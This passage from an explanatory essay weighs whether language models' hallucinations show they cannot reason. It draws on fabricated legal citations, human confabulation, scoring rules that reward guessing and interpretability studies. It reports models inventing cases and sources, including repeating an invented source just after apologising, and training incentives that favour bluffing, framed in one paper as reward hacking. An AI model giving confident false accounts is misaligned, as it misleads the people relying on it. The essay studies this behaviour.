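A model could also make the opposite error and draw a bad inference from a true premise. Yudkowsky and Soares quote a real case, *Thomas v. Roach*, for the point that verbal threats are too minor a crime to create a strong interest in arrest. A model might cite it correctly, then conclude that the police have little interest in arresting an armed robber because he also shouted threats. Looking up the cases would show that *Carson* is made up, but it would not help detect this misuse of *Thomas*.

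A passage in Language Log's *LLMs can't reason?* explains why factual and logical errors need different remedies. Search engines and databases may be able to catch what it calls empirical hallucination, because this "concerns this particular world". Consistency and entailment have to hold in all possible worlds, and a model can't look up whether an arbitrary new argument is logically correct.

This counts against premise 2, since a system can reason well from something false. But a critic can reply that the model should not have used *Carson* in the first place. Choosing and checking premises is part of reasoning too, so a false premise can't always be separated from a failure of reasoning.

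Yudkowsky and Soares quote two fictitious cases, *Carson*, cited as 115 F.3d 64 and dated 2005, and *Walburg v. Jones*, cited as 212 F.3d 146 and dated 2012. The number before "F.3d" is the volume of the Federal Reporter, and the volumes are published in numerical order. The two real cases they quote are *Thomas v. Roach*, in volume 165, from 1999, and *Jones v. Parmley*, in volume 465, from 2006. Volume 115 must therefore be older than volume 165, so it can't contain a case from 2005. Volume 212 must fall between 1999 and 2006, so it can't contain a case from 2012. Anyone with the two real citations could work this out without a law book, so missing it is a failure of inference as well as of knowledge. If an invented citation had a plausible date, this check wouldn't catch it, and only knowledge of the cases would help.

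Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, tried to measure how often models give wrong answers about things they know. They paired scientists with similar careers, wrote a description that fitted both, and added one fact that ruled one of them out. In a typical case, the description fitted both Albert Einstein and Enrico Fermi, and the added fact was that the physicist did not formulate special relativity. The model had to choose between the two names without searching the web. Separately, the researchers asked it two questions about the facts the choice depended on. If it answered both correctly and still chose the wrong scientist, missing knowledge was a poor explanation for the mistake.

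The table gives the results for 2,925 questions, with each model run at a lower and a higher setting for how much it thinks before answering.

| Model | Wrong choices, less thinking | Wrong choices, more thinking | Share of wrong choices with both facts right, less thinking | Same share, more thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | 6.2% | 61% | 36% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 37.2% | 10.6% | 55% | 45% |
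| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.5% | 3.2% | 78% | 80% |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.8% | 10.3% | 58% | 53% |

Gemini's low error rate calls for some caution because Hu and colleagues used Gemini to help write the questions. A model may also have guessed the answer to a factual question correctly, which would inflate the shares on the right. Still, models had given the relevant facts correctly for between a third and four fifths of the wrong choices. When the researchers put both scientists' profiles in the prompt, six of the eight model settings made no errors, and the worst had an error rate of 3.4%.

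The models could evidently compare two profiles they were given, and they could usually state the facts one at a time. But when making the comparison, they sometimes failed to use a fact they could state. It seems fair to call this bad reasoning, as we would if a detective knew about a suspect's alibi but forgot to consider it. Hu and colleagues suspect that strong associations from training keep the models from using the decisive fact, but they observed only the models' behaviour. A simple preference for famous names does not explain the failures, since every model setting produced fewer errors when the wrong scientist was the more famous one.

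They found similar errors on 500 everyday questions whose prompts contained the decisive information. In one, an inspector is waiting to test the brake battery on a trailer, and the user asks whether to tow the trailer there or walk over without it. A model recommended walking. Error rates ranged from 3.6% for Gemini to 36.4% for DeepSeek. The questions required no obscure knowledge, so these look like errors of inference.

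Reasoning models can do the same in the middle of a chain of thought. *Reasoning Error from Known Fact* (2026) describes "context-sensitive factual hallucinations", in which a model has the relevant knowledge but the surrounding reasoning leads it to write something false. The paper finds these very common among the hallucinations of reasoning models. An earlier paper, *Detecting LLM Fact-conflicting Hallucinations Enhanced by Temporal-logic-based Reasoning* (2025), attributed about half of older models' errors to bad inference and 42% to wrong knowledge, with some errors in both groups. The distinction is useful, but a hallucination does not by itself reveal its cause, and some hallucinations are evidence of bad reasoning.

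### Would a reasoner notice?

The reliability version of the argument relies on these failures to check. The essayist Freddie deBoer states it most plainly in *LLM Hallucination Seems Like a Very Big Problem, Not a Mere Speedbump*. The week after OpenAI released GPT-5, he asked that model and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash for quotations and citations on very specific questions. They gave him invented sources. When he objected, their replies contained an apology, an assurance that the next source was real, and another invented source. deBoer asks why a system that can tell that a source is fake would supply it in the first place. He answers that language models do not think, and that "there is no being there to notice this problem". Marcus made a similar point, telling Big Think that "a genuinely intelligent system should be able to do a sanity check."

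This version is the most persuasive, because people expect someone who reasons to catch their own mistakes, or at least not to repeat them a minute later. But deBoer's exchanges don't show whether the models detected anything. A model that writes "you're right, that source does not exist" may have checked its memory of the literature, or it may be going along with an annoyed user. One could test this with a control like the one that exposed Clever Hans, by accusing the model of inventing a source that is real. If it apologises for that one too, its apologies are not evidence that it can recognise a fake. That would remove deBoer's puzzle, but it would not count in the model's favour.

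*PhantomBench* (2026) has some evidence that checking depends on how the user words the question. Reasoning models were more likely to abstain when the prompt asked whether something existed, but failed substantially more on the benchmark's other types of prompt. The models seem to have a capacity for checking that only some questions bring out. This inconsistency is a serious defect in a research assistant, but it does not fit the claim that a model can never respond to the difference between real and invented things.

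The reliability version also depends on defining a reasoner as something that nearly always notices its errors. That standard is much higher than the one we apply to people, who can sincerely believe things they have made up.

### People who reason and confabulate

The best-known example comes from the neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga's work with split-brain patients. Surgeons had cut the main bundle of fibres between the two halves of these patients' brains to control severe epilepsy. Each half receives what appears on the opposite side of the visual field, and in most people the left half controls speech. In an experiment from the 1970s, Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed a patient, P.S., a chicken's claw on the right and a snowy scene on the left, so that each half of his brain received only one of the images. When he then chose matching pictures from a set, he pointed to a chicken with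 his right hand and a shovel with his left.

The shovel went with the snow, but P.S.'s left hemisphere, which could talk, had not seen any snow. When the researchers asked him about his choices, he said that the claw went with the chicken and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. His explanation for the shovel was false, but it was a sensible inference from what his left hemisphere knew. Gazzaniga later called the system that produces such accounts "the interpreter".

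Korsakoff's syndrome is a severe memory disorder caused by a lack of vitamin B1, usually in people who have drunk heavily for years. A patient who has been in hospital for weeks may tell a doctor who asks that he was at work yesterday, and he appears to believe it. Producing false memories in this way is called confabulation. In 1987 the neuropsychiatrist Michael Kopelman compared how such patients, people with Alzheimer's disease and healthy volunteers recalled short stories. After a longer delay, the healthy volunteers made errors like the patients'. Kopelman suggested that confabulation in answer to a question may be a normal response to a weak memory. He distinguished it from spontaneous confabulation, which he linked to frontal lobe damage.

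People without brain damage also make up explanations for their choices. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described a study that asked shoppers to pick the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left, yet none of them mentioned its position when explaining the choice. When the researchers asked whether the position might have mattered, nearly all of them denied it.

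These people invented things without noticing, and nobody would conclude that the shoppers couldn't reason. That is enough to refute premise 2 as a general principle, but it does not show that language models reason, since something can make errors without reasoning. Marcus rightly warns against taking comfort in errors that superficially look human. He notes that people say false things because they lie, misremember or fail to think, among other reasons, while a model's errors come from a different process.

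Model hallucination differs considerably from these human cases. The shoppers were wrong about the causes of their own choices, which people may have little information about, while a model can invent a book, a judge or a chemical compound. Healthy people do not routinely make up sources, but the models in *HalluHard* often made unsupported claims when they had no web search. A model that invents a source is working normally, unlike P.S. and the Korsakoff patients, who had brain damage.

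Correction also works differently. A lawyer who has cited a fictitious case will probably remember the embarrassment for life. Correcting a chatbot does not ordinarily change its parameters, so the correction lasts only as long as the conversation or whatever notes the system keeps, and deBoer's examples show that it may not last even that long. Being unable to learn permanently from a mistake is a severe handicap for a reasoner, and it may be the most important practical difference between a chatbot and a colleague, but it doesn't prove that no reasoning takes place. A patient with Korsakoff's syndrome may also forget a correction within minutes, yet he can still follow an argument in front of him.

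### How errors add up

There is a mathematical form of the reliability version. Suppose that an argument has *n* steps, that each step is right with probability *p*, and that errors at different steps are independent. The chance of getting through with no error is then *pⁿ*. With 100 steps at 99% each,

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37,

so nearly two attempts in three contain at least one mistake. With 1,000 steps the chance of a clean run falls to about 1 in 23,000. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, used this kind of calculation in 2023 to argue that models which write one token after another could not be made reliable. Yudkowsky and Soares make the same point informally when they write that designing a moon rocket takes long chains of thinking with a very low error rate.

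The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that errors are independent. Suppose a model makes no mistakes on nine problems out of ten and gets a tenth of the steps wrong on the other one. Its average accuracy is 99% per step, but its chance of finishing a randomly chosen 100-step problem without a mistake is about 90%, because its errors are concentrated in the problems it can't do.

The calculation also assumes that the model never corrects an error. Suppose it reviews every step and fixes nine errors in ten. The rate of surviving errors drops from 1% to 0.1% per step, and the chance that all 100 steps end up right rises to 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%. Checking also breaks the assumption that steps are independent, because what the model writes later depends on whether an earlier step was wrong. For example, a contradiction at step 60 can make it recheck step 12. Mathematics offers many ways to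 check, such as trying a small case, substituting an answer back into the equation, or deriving the result by another route.

Checking does not help if the checker misses the same errors that the writer makes. In the worst case it catches nothing, and the figure goes back to 37%. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* reports findings that reasoning models tend to amplify the inaccuracies in their chains of thought instead of correcting them. Amplification does not change the chance of a run with no errors, which depends only on how likely the model is to make an error when every earlier step is correct, but it does make a run harder to correct after an error.

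We therefore need to measure how well models repair their errors, and long successful answers provide evidence of this. If Claude Opus 5 had written 100,000 tokens on one of its Olympiad problems, well within its limit, and each token had carried an independent one-in-10,000 chance of a fatal, unrepaired error, it would have solved that problem about once in 22,000 attempts. A model that gets full marks after working at such length must either make fatal errors far less often than that or repair most of them.

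### A limitation and a misalignment

Yudkowsky and Soares say that hallucination reveals "both a limitation and a misalignment", but they do not use it to argue that models can't reason. The limitation is unreliability. In mid-2025, a year before that Olympiad result, they thought it was a big obstacle to major scientific work. They did not know whether it would hold AI back for years or whether a single clever idea would remove it.

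Yudkowsky and Soares use "misalignment" to mean a gap between what a system does and what its users want. The user wants a brief that will stand up in court, but training has produced something that sounds like a confident lawyer. They argue that telling the model to say "I don't know" when it doesn't know may not close the gap, because the model may then write like a lawyer who would admit ignorance but who knows the precedents and so has none to admit. They leave open whether the model has a motive to imitate lawyers, many motives that happen to add up to the same behaviour, or internal machinery that isn't usefully described in terms of motives.

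If they are right about the misalignment, premise 1 has another explanation. A model might invent a citation because it cannot tell that the case is unfamiliar, or because training favoured inventing one even though the model could have admitted that it didn't know. Only the first is a lack of ability. Developers can try to tell the two apart by rewarding admissions of ignorance without teaching the model any new facts. If the model then invents fewer cases and still cites the real ones it knows, it could already distinguish familiar cases from unfamiliar ones to some extent.

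## Why do models that solve hard problems still invent facts?

Learning to write proofs does not teach a model the birthday of someone its training text never mentioned. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) base a theory of hallucination on such facts. They argue that pretraining makes a model guess at facts it cannot know, and that the usual way of marking tests then favours models that keep guessing. Their work first appeared in 2025 as a preprint from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, and Nature published a revised version in April 2026.

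### From writing statements to judging them

Kalai and colleagues compare writing true statements with judging whether a given statement is true. Writing them seems at least as hard, because a model that never writes a false statement must in effect reject every one it could have written.

They make this precise with a test called Is-It-Valid. Half of its items are valid statements drawn from the training text, which they assume contains no errors. The other half are plausible errors picked at random. Any language model can take the test without extra training, because it already gives every statement a probability. If there are |E| possible errors, the model counts as accepting a statement when its probability for that statement is above 1/|E|, and as rejecting it otherwise. They then prove that

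error rate ≥ 2 × misjudgement rate − |V|/|E| − δ.

The error rate is the share of the model's output that is false, the misjudgement rate is the share of test items the model gets wrong, and |V| is the number of valid statements.

The factor of 2 arises because errors make up half of the test. If the model wrongly accepts a false statement, it writes that statement with a probability above 1/|E|. The statement is only 1/(2|E|) of the test, so it adds at least twice as much to the error rate as to the misjudgement rate. If the model instead rejects many true statements, it gives each of them very little probability. A well-calibrated model must then spread the missing probability over unlikely statements, and when errors greatly outnumber valid statements, nearly all of it goes to errors.

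The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the share of the model's output made up of statements it accepts and the share of the training text made up of those same statements. Pretraining tends to make δ small, because if the model wrote these statements too often or too rarely overall, scaling their probabilities down or up would reduce the training penalty.

Suppose that the training text always gives a date when someone's birthday comes up, but never mentions one particular person. The model can do no better than give each of 365 dates a probability of 1/365. There are 364 wrong dates, so the threshold is 1/364, and the model rejects every date, including the right one. It therefore misjudges the whole valid half of the test, which makes its misjudgement rate 0.5, and δ is zero because no date passes the threshold. There are two valid responses, the right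 date and "I don't know", so the bound is

2 × 0.5 − 2/364 − 0 ≈ 0.995.

The model's actual error rate is 364/365, or about 0.997.

A model that always wrote "I don't know" would make no errors. Its δ would be 1, because it would put all its probability on a response that never appears in the training text, and the bound would drop below zero. The theorem therefore allows for a model that never states a falsehood, but not for one that both matches its training text closely and avoids errors about facts it could not have learned.

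### What facts seen once can reveal

We can estimate how common facts missing from a training text are, even though we can't list them all. Alan Turing devised the method for a more general problem, estimating how often the next item in a sample will be of a kind not seen before. His estimate is the fraction of the sample made up of items that occur exactly once. Kalai and colleagues call the equivalent fraction for facts the *singleton rate*.

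Suppose a training text contains 1,000 statements about birthdays. Of these, 800 are about famous people who come up several times each, and 200 are about people who come up only once, perhaps in an obituary. If we remove one statement at random, there is a 20% chance that the remaining 999 don't mention the same person. So the next birthday question from the same source has about a 20% chance of being about someone the model has never seen. The model will guess wrong on 364 out of 365 of those questions, which gives an overall error rate of about 20%.

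This is the reasoning behind the claim that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a base model (one that has only been pretrained) should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The model may remember all 200 of the birthdays that appear once in the example, so the claim is not that it forgets them. Their number matters because it indicates how many other people the text left out.

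The full theorem contains some corrections. With *N* training examples, and with a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ,

where |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. For 1,000 statements the third term is larger than 1, so the theorem guarantees nothing. For 100 million it is about 0.015, and a singleton rate of 20% guarantees an error rate of about 18% if δ is zero. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated model need not do much worse than the singleton rate.

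The result fits the fact that models rarely get national capitals wrong, since every capital appears many times in the training text. It fits invented citations less well. Kalai and colleagues point out that authors publicise their work, so a typical paper turns up on web pages, in CVs and in other papers' references. Citations should therefore have a low singleton rate, yet models are notorious for making them up. Kalai and colleagues attribute this to neural networks storing titles less reliably than a database would. That is plausible, but it means the singleton rate does not explain the best-known kind of hallucination.

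### Why a theorem differs from a birthday

Suppose a model has never seen the sum of the first 100 odd numbers. It can try small cases, such as 1 + 3 = 4, 1 + 3 + 5 = 9 and 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 16. These are all squares, and the pattern continues because adding the next odd number to *n*² gives *n*² + (2*n* + 1) = (*n* + 1)², which is the next square. The sum is therefore 100² = 10,000. The model can work out the answer from the question alone and check each step, given some familiar algebra and enough computation.

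No amount of algebra will produce a stranger's birthday. Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, prove a version of this. Let *A* be the true answer, *M* the trained model and *R* its final response, and let I(*X*; *Y*) be the amount of information that *X* carries about *Y*. Then, for any given question,

I(*A*; *R*) ≤ I(*A*; *M*).

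A model's response can't contain more information about the answer than the model already had, no matter how long it thinks or how many attempts it compares. If the model has no information about someone's birthday, a general formula limits its chance of being right to at most about 12%, and direct counting gives a chance of 1 in 365.

This is the main reason to think that reasoning and hallucination can coexist. A model could make no mistakes in mathematics and still have no information about that birthday. Whether it then invents a date or admits that it doesn't know depends on how training taught it to respond when it lacks the answer, which skill at proofs does not determine.

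Reasoning removes errors when the question contains the information the model needs. In the 2025 preprint, OpenAI describes asking DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK. In ten trials it answered 2 or 3. The related reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out and correctly counted one. Language models receive text as tokens such as "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K", so the letters are not directly visible to them, but a chain of thought can work around this.

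A model may, however, have stored a fact that it fails to recall when asked directly. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To check whether a model had stored a fact, they turned thinking off and gave the model the original passage up to the missing word. They then asked about the same fact in four ways, two of them in reverse. For example, a model might know that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club, but fail when asked which band played its first gig there.

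The strongest models had stored 95–98% of the facts. Without thinking, they failed to recall 26–34%, and with thinking only 11–12%. When a reasoning model had stored a fact but could not recall it directly, thinking recovered it 40–65% of the time. When the model had not stored the fact, thinking produced the right answer in at most a fifth of cases, presumably by inference or a good guess. These results roughly fit Zhao and colleagues' inequality, since thinking helps mainly when the model has stored the fact.

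*Thinking to Recall* (2026) suggests two reasons why writing out reasoning helps a model even with facts that need no derivation. The extra tokens give the model more computation whatever they contain, and writing down related facts can lead it to the right one. Choosing chains of thought whose stated facts are all true also improves accuracy.

These results suggest that many wrong answers about well-documented facts come from poor recall. They don't show that models have stored 95% of everything people ask about, because Wikipedia covers relatively prominent subjects. Kalai and colleagues' model of arbitrary facts applies best to details that the training text mentioned rarely or never.

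### Does the bound apply to chatbots?

Kalai and colleagues prove their bound for any language model, but it constrains the model only when δ is small, and later training can make δ large. They write that hallucinations are inevitable "only for base models". A program that answered from a fixed database and a calculator, and replied "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate. The theorem explains how guessing arises but does not prove that a chatbot must keep guessing.

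A model has to be badly calibrated to stop hallucinating, but only in the theorem's sense of the word. There, "calibrated" means that a model's output matches the training text in a certain way, whereas it ordinarily means that a model's confidence matches how often it is right. A chatbot that declines to answer whenever it is unsure departs from its training text, where people seldom write "I don't know" after a question, but its confidence may still closely match how often it is right.

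Good calibration in the ordinary sense doesn't remove hallucination either. Kalai and colleagues describe a model that always answers wrongly and always reports zero confidence, so it is perfectly calibrated yet hallucinates every time. A model also has to act on its uncertainty by declining or hedging, which need not take great ability. OpenAI points out that a small model that can't understand Māori can simply decline a question in Māori, while a model that understands some has to estimate how reliable its answer is.

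Experiments with much simpler models support the trade-off in the theorem. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) tested n-gram models, which predict each word from the few before it. The hallucination rate rose roughly in a straight line with the share of facts that appeared only once in training. Giving extra weight to 312 training examples, about 6% of the corpus, made calibration worse and in some cases halved the hallucination rate. The effect is in the direction the theorem predicts, but these tests don't show how large it would be in a modern chatbot.

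Theoretical work in 2026 has mostly refined the result. *Innovation* (2026) examines Kalai and Vempala's 2024 forerunner of the bound, whose error term grows with the size of the training corpus. For a large enough corpus, the bound no longer guarantees any hallucination unless one adds an assumption about how evenly probability is spread. *Innovation* also distinguishes the claim that a calibrated model must hallucinate from the stronger claim that its hallucination rate must be close to the share of facts it has not seen, and it derives new lower bounds to complement the old one. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) studies idealised algorithms that learn to generate a language from examples. It proves a strict hierarchy in which allowing a higher error rate makes it possible to generate collections of languages that cannot be generated at a lower rate. These results are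 too abstract to predict any particular chatbot's error rate.

### Marking that rewards a guess

Kalai and colleagues blame the way tests are scored for the fact that later training hasn't stopped models from guessing. If a test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, a guess with probability *p* of being right earns *p* points on average, while "I don't know" earns none. Guessing therefore gives a better expected score however small *p* is. On 1,000 unknown birthdays, a model that guesses will score two or three points on average, while one that always answers "I don't know" will score zero.

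Most influential tests work this way. Of ten that Kalai and colleagues reviewed, nine mark answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for declining. Their comparison of two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, the set of factual questions, shows what this can conceal:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |

A developer who looked only at accuracy would prefer o4-mini, although it was wrong on more than three quarters of the questions. When instructed to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini got 20.2%. GPT-5-mini's lower score in the ordinary test therefore reflected caution rather than a lack of knowledge.

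Tests affect training indirectly, because developers choose data and training methods partly by their effect on test scores. Training can also create the same incentive directly. If a verifiable reward is 1 for a matching answer and 0 for everything else, "I don't know" gets the same reward as a wrong answer and is never reinforced.

The proposed remedy is to charge for wrong answers. Let a right answer earn 1 point, "I don't know" earn 0, and a wrong answer cost *L* points. The expected score of a guess is then

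*p* − (1 − *p*)*L*,

which is above zero only if *p* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*). To make guessing worthwhile only above some confidence target *t*, set *L*/(1 + *L*) equal to *t* and solve for *L*. The result is

*L* = *t*/(1 − *t*).

For *t* = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The preprint gives 2, which is a slip.) If a model is 50% confident, the expected score from guessing is 0.5 − 0.5 × 3 = −1, so it should decline. The table gives the expected score of a guess under several targets.

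| Confidence target | Penalty for a wrong answer | Guess at 50% confidence | Guess at 75% confidence | Guess at 90% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary marking) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −4 | −1.5 | 0 |

Penalizing wrong answers is an old idea, and some school examinations do it. Kalai and colleagues add that the question itself should state the penalty, which they call an *open rubric*. A model can then guess when there is no penalty and decline to answer when the penalty is large. They also want these rules in the main tests that developers compete on, because a few separate hallucination tests would have little influence by comparison.

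One experiment tested a simple method for reducing hallucinations on SimpleQA, using Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered a question twice and declined if its two answers disagreed. Under ordinary marking, which doesn't penalize errors, the method lowered every model's score. Gemini's accuracy, for example, fell from 71% to 61%, even though it made fewer errors. With a stated penalty of 1 point per error, the method raised every model's score, and Gemini's rose from 0.46 to 0.55.

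The models declined to answer more often as the stated penalty for a wrong answer rose, with one exception, but still not often enough. Without the two-answer method, all four scored below zero when the penalty was 3 or 9 points, and would have done better answering "I don't know" to every question.

The rule has limitations, some of which Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. People rarely tell a chatbot how confident it should be before it answers. Sorting responses into right, wrong and declined also leaves no place for a useful partial answer such as "sometime in autumn". And the theory does not show how much of the problem incentives cause. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that Kalai and colleagues name both missing knowledge and the reward for guessing as causes but do not separate them by experiment. It proposes comparing questions about obscure but real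 things with questions that have no answer. The model can retrieve about equally little in both cases, but the honest reply differs, so missing knowledge alone would not easily explain a difference in its behaviour.

### How a familiar name can switch off caution

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) examines what happens inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024. The researchers built a more readable approximation of the model out of 30 million "features", many of which become active for a recognisable concept, such as Texas. They traced how the features affected one another on a given prompt, then tested their conclusions by strengthening or suppressing features in the original model.

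One of their prompts concerned Michael Batkin, a name the model did not recognise. When they gave it "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" to complete, it continued with pickleball. When they asked it as a chatbot which sport he plays, it replied that it could find no definite record of such a sports figure. A group of "can't answer" features inside the model made it more likely to decline. These features seem to be active by default whenever a user asks the chatbot something.

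The model answered "Basketball" for Michael Jordan. Features that respond to well-known people and to questions with known answers had suppressed the "can't answer" group. When the researchers activated these "known answer" features for Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. When they suppressed the same features for Jordan, the model sometimes gave answers that suggested uncertainty.

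This mechanism can fail. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. It declined to answer the same question about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher and one of the study's authors. Karpathy's name had weakly activated the "known answer" features, although the model did not have a correct answer ready. When the researchers suppressed those features strongly enough, the model declined to name a paper by Karpathy too.

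The mechanism appears to treat familiarity with a name as a sign that the model knows the particular fact. That would help explain why invented citations so often attach a real author to the wrong paper. The mechanism also suggests that later training taught the model to make some use of the difference between familiar and unfamiliar names, which is hard to reconcile with the view that a model treats all plausible text alike.

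The same study found that this model could also combine facts in steps. To complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", it activated features for Texas and then for Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, the answer changed to Sacramento. They also found evidence of a memorised shortcut, but the intermediate step clearly affected the answer. This small model from 2024 therefore did a little of the reasoning that the process criterion requires, even though it also credited Karpathy with someone else's paper.

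These examples are selected successes. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that they often had to change features far beyond their normal strength to get an effect. Activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan, so the account is incomplete. Whether the model declines also depends on more than what it knows. A later update in the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic publishes this research, found that asking the model to play a child strengthened an "I don't know" feature even for a question it could normally answer.

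Results from a second model offer some support. According to the forum post *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, Ferrando and colleagues found corresponding features in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, and confirmed their effect by intervening on them. Whether the much larger models of late 2026 work the same way is an open question.

### What search tools change

Zhao and colleagues' theorem describes a model that is limited to what it learned in training, and a search tool removes that limit. They gave GPT-5-mini questions about hard-to-find facts, with and without search. With search, more thinking raised its accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% and cut its wrong answers from 16.6% to 8.0% of all questions. It declined to answer the remaining 39%. Without search, it used nearly 20 times as many reasoning tokens for no gain in accuracy, and its share of wrong answers rose by more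 than ten percentage points. The evidence on how thinking affects hallucination in other models is mixed.

Search is probably the most useful remedy for invented facts, but it doesn't remove the incentive to guess. If a search finds nothing and the grading gives no credit for declining to answer, a guess still has the higher expected score. Search also does little to help when a model misreads a document it already has, as happened with the trial transcript in New Mexico. And some facts aren't recorded anywhere a model can look, such as the birthday of someone who has never made it public, so the best answer is that the model doesn't know.

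## Does training a model to reason make it hallucinate more?

In April 2025 OpenAI released two reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini. They were strong at mathematics and programming, but they made up facts about people more often than the older reasoning model o1. OpenAI tested all three on PersonQA, a set of questions about people that can be answered from public facts. According to the system card for o3 and o4-mini (OpenAI, 2025), o3 hallucinated on 33% of the questions, o4-mini on 48% and o1 on 16%.

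Simon Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, doubted that the figures deserved the dozens of headlines they received, and pointed out that OpenAI seemed to have shared no further details of PersonQA. All three models are now long out of date, but the result raised the good question of whether teaching a model to reason makes it hallucinate more.

The PersonQA results can't show whether reasoning training increases hallucination, because all the models compared, including o1, were reasoning models. OpenAI had expected o4-mini to do badly because smaller models know less. It observed that o3 makes "more claims overall", and so more right claims as well as more wrong ones, but said that finding the cause would take more research.

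### Three ways to count the same errors

If a model hallucinates more because it answers more questions, the conclusion depends on how we measure hallucination. Suppose we ask two models 100 questions each. Model A gets 40 right and 30 wrong, and declines 30. Model B gets 60 right and 30 wrong, and declines 10.

| Wrong answers as a share of | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| all questions | 30/100 = 30% | 30/100 = 30% |
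| answers given | 30/70 ≈ 43% | 30/90 ≈ 33% |
| questions the model did not get right | 30/60 = 50% | 30/40 = 75% |

The models tie if we divide the number of wrong answers by all questions. B looks better if we divide by the answers it gave, and much worse if we divide by the questions it didn't answer correctly. Any of these ratios can be called a "hallucination rate".

Someone reading a model's answer mainly wants to know what share of the answers it gives are wrong. The share of wrong answers among all the questions a model fails to answer correctly, including those it declines, better reflects what the model does when it lacks the answer, so it comes closest to measuring a tendency to bluff. But this rate can also rise when a model learns more. If B learned the answers to the ten questions it had declined, it would have 70 right, 30 wrong and none declined, and its rate would rise from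 75% to 100% with no new errors.

The system card describes its hallucination rate only as how often the model hallucinated. The rate is probably a share of all questions, because the card gives o4-mini a rate of 79% on SimpleQA, close to the 76.8% of all questions that Kalai and colleagues reported it got wrong. If so, the PersonQA results work out as follows.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Neither | Wrong, of answers given | Wrong, of questions not right |
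|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% | 25% | 30% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% | 36% | 80% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% | 57% | 75% |

Per 100 questions, o3 answered 29 more than o1 did, with 12 more right answers and 17 more wrong ones. OpenAI's explanation is therefore correct but incomplete, because most of the extra answers were wrong. o3 was worse than o1 on every measure of error, but whether it was worse than o4-mini depends on the measure.

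### One pair of models, two verdicts

Two research groups compared DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, with DeepSeek-V3, its counterpart without the reasoning training. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that R1 was more factual than V3, while *The Hallucination Dilemma* (Li and Ng, 2025) found that it was less factual. Higher figures are better throughout the table.

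| Test | What counts as success | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (Yao and colleagues) | Right answer | 23.8% | 28.5% |
| TriviaQA (Yao and colleagues) | Right answer | 76.8% | 79.0% |
| TruthfulQA (Li and Ng) | Truthful answer | 53.0% | 45.2% |
| HalluQA (Li and Ng) | Truthful answer | 59.1% | 51.1% |
| HaluEval-QA (Li and Ng) | Right judgement of candidate answers | 70.6% | 51.8% |

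The tests measure different things. SimpleQA and TriviaQA test recall of particular facts, and Calderon and colleagues found that thinking can help a model recall facts it has stored. TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, and HalluQA is a Chinese test that Li and Ng scored in the same way. In HaluEval-QA, the model has to pick the correct one of two answers. Li and Ng reviewed 200 HaluEval questions that V3 got right and R1 got wrong, and traced most of the errors to a false step in the reasoning. R1 may well be better than V3 at retrieving facts but also more likely to reject a correct fact because of faulty reasoning.

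Another problem is that Yao and colleagues measure hallucination by accuracy, which doesn't distinguish wrong answers from questions the model declined to answer. By that measure, o3 hallucinated less than o1 on PersonQA, because it got 59% right against o1's 47%, even though it gave twice as many wrong answers. R1's higher accuracy shows that it recalled more, but we would need to know how often each model declined to tell whether R1 also invented less.

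Yao and colleagues argue that the effect depends on the training recipe. Developers trained R1 and three other models in the study with the full recipe, first fine-tuning them on examples of long chains of thought and then using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. All four beat their non-reasoning counterparts on both tests, by 0.6 to 4.7 percentage points.

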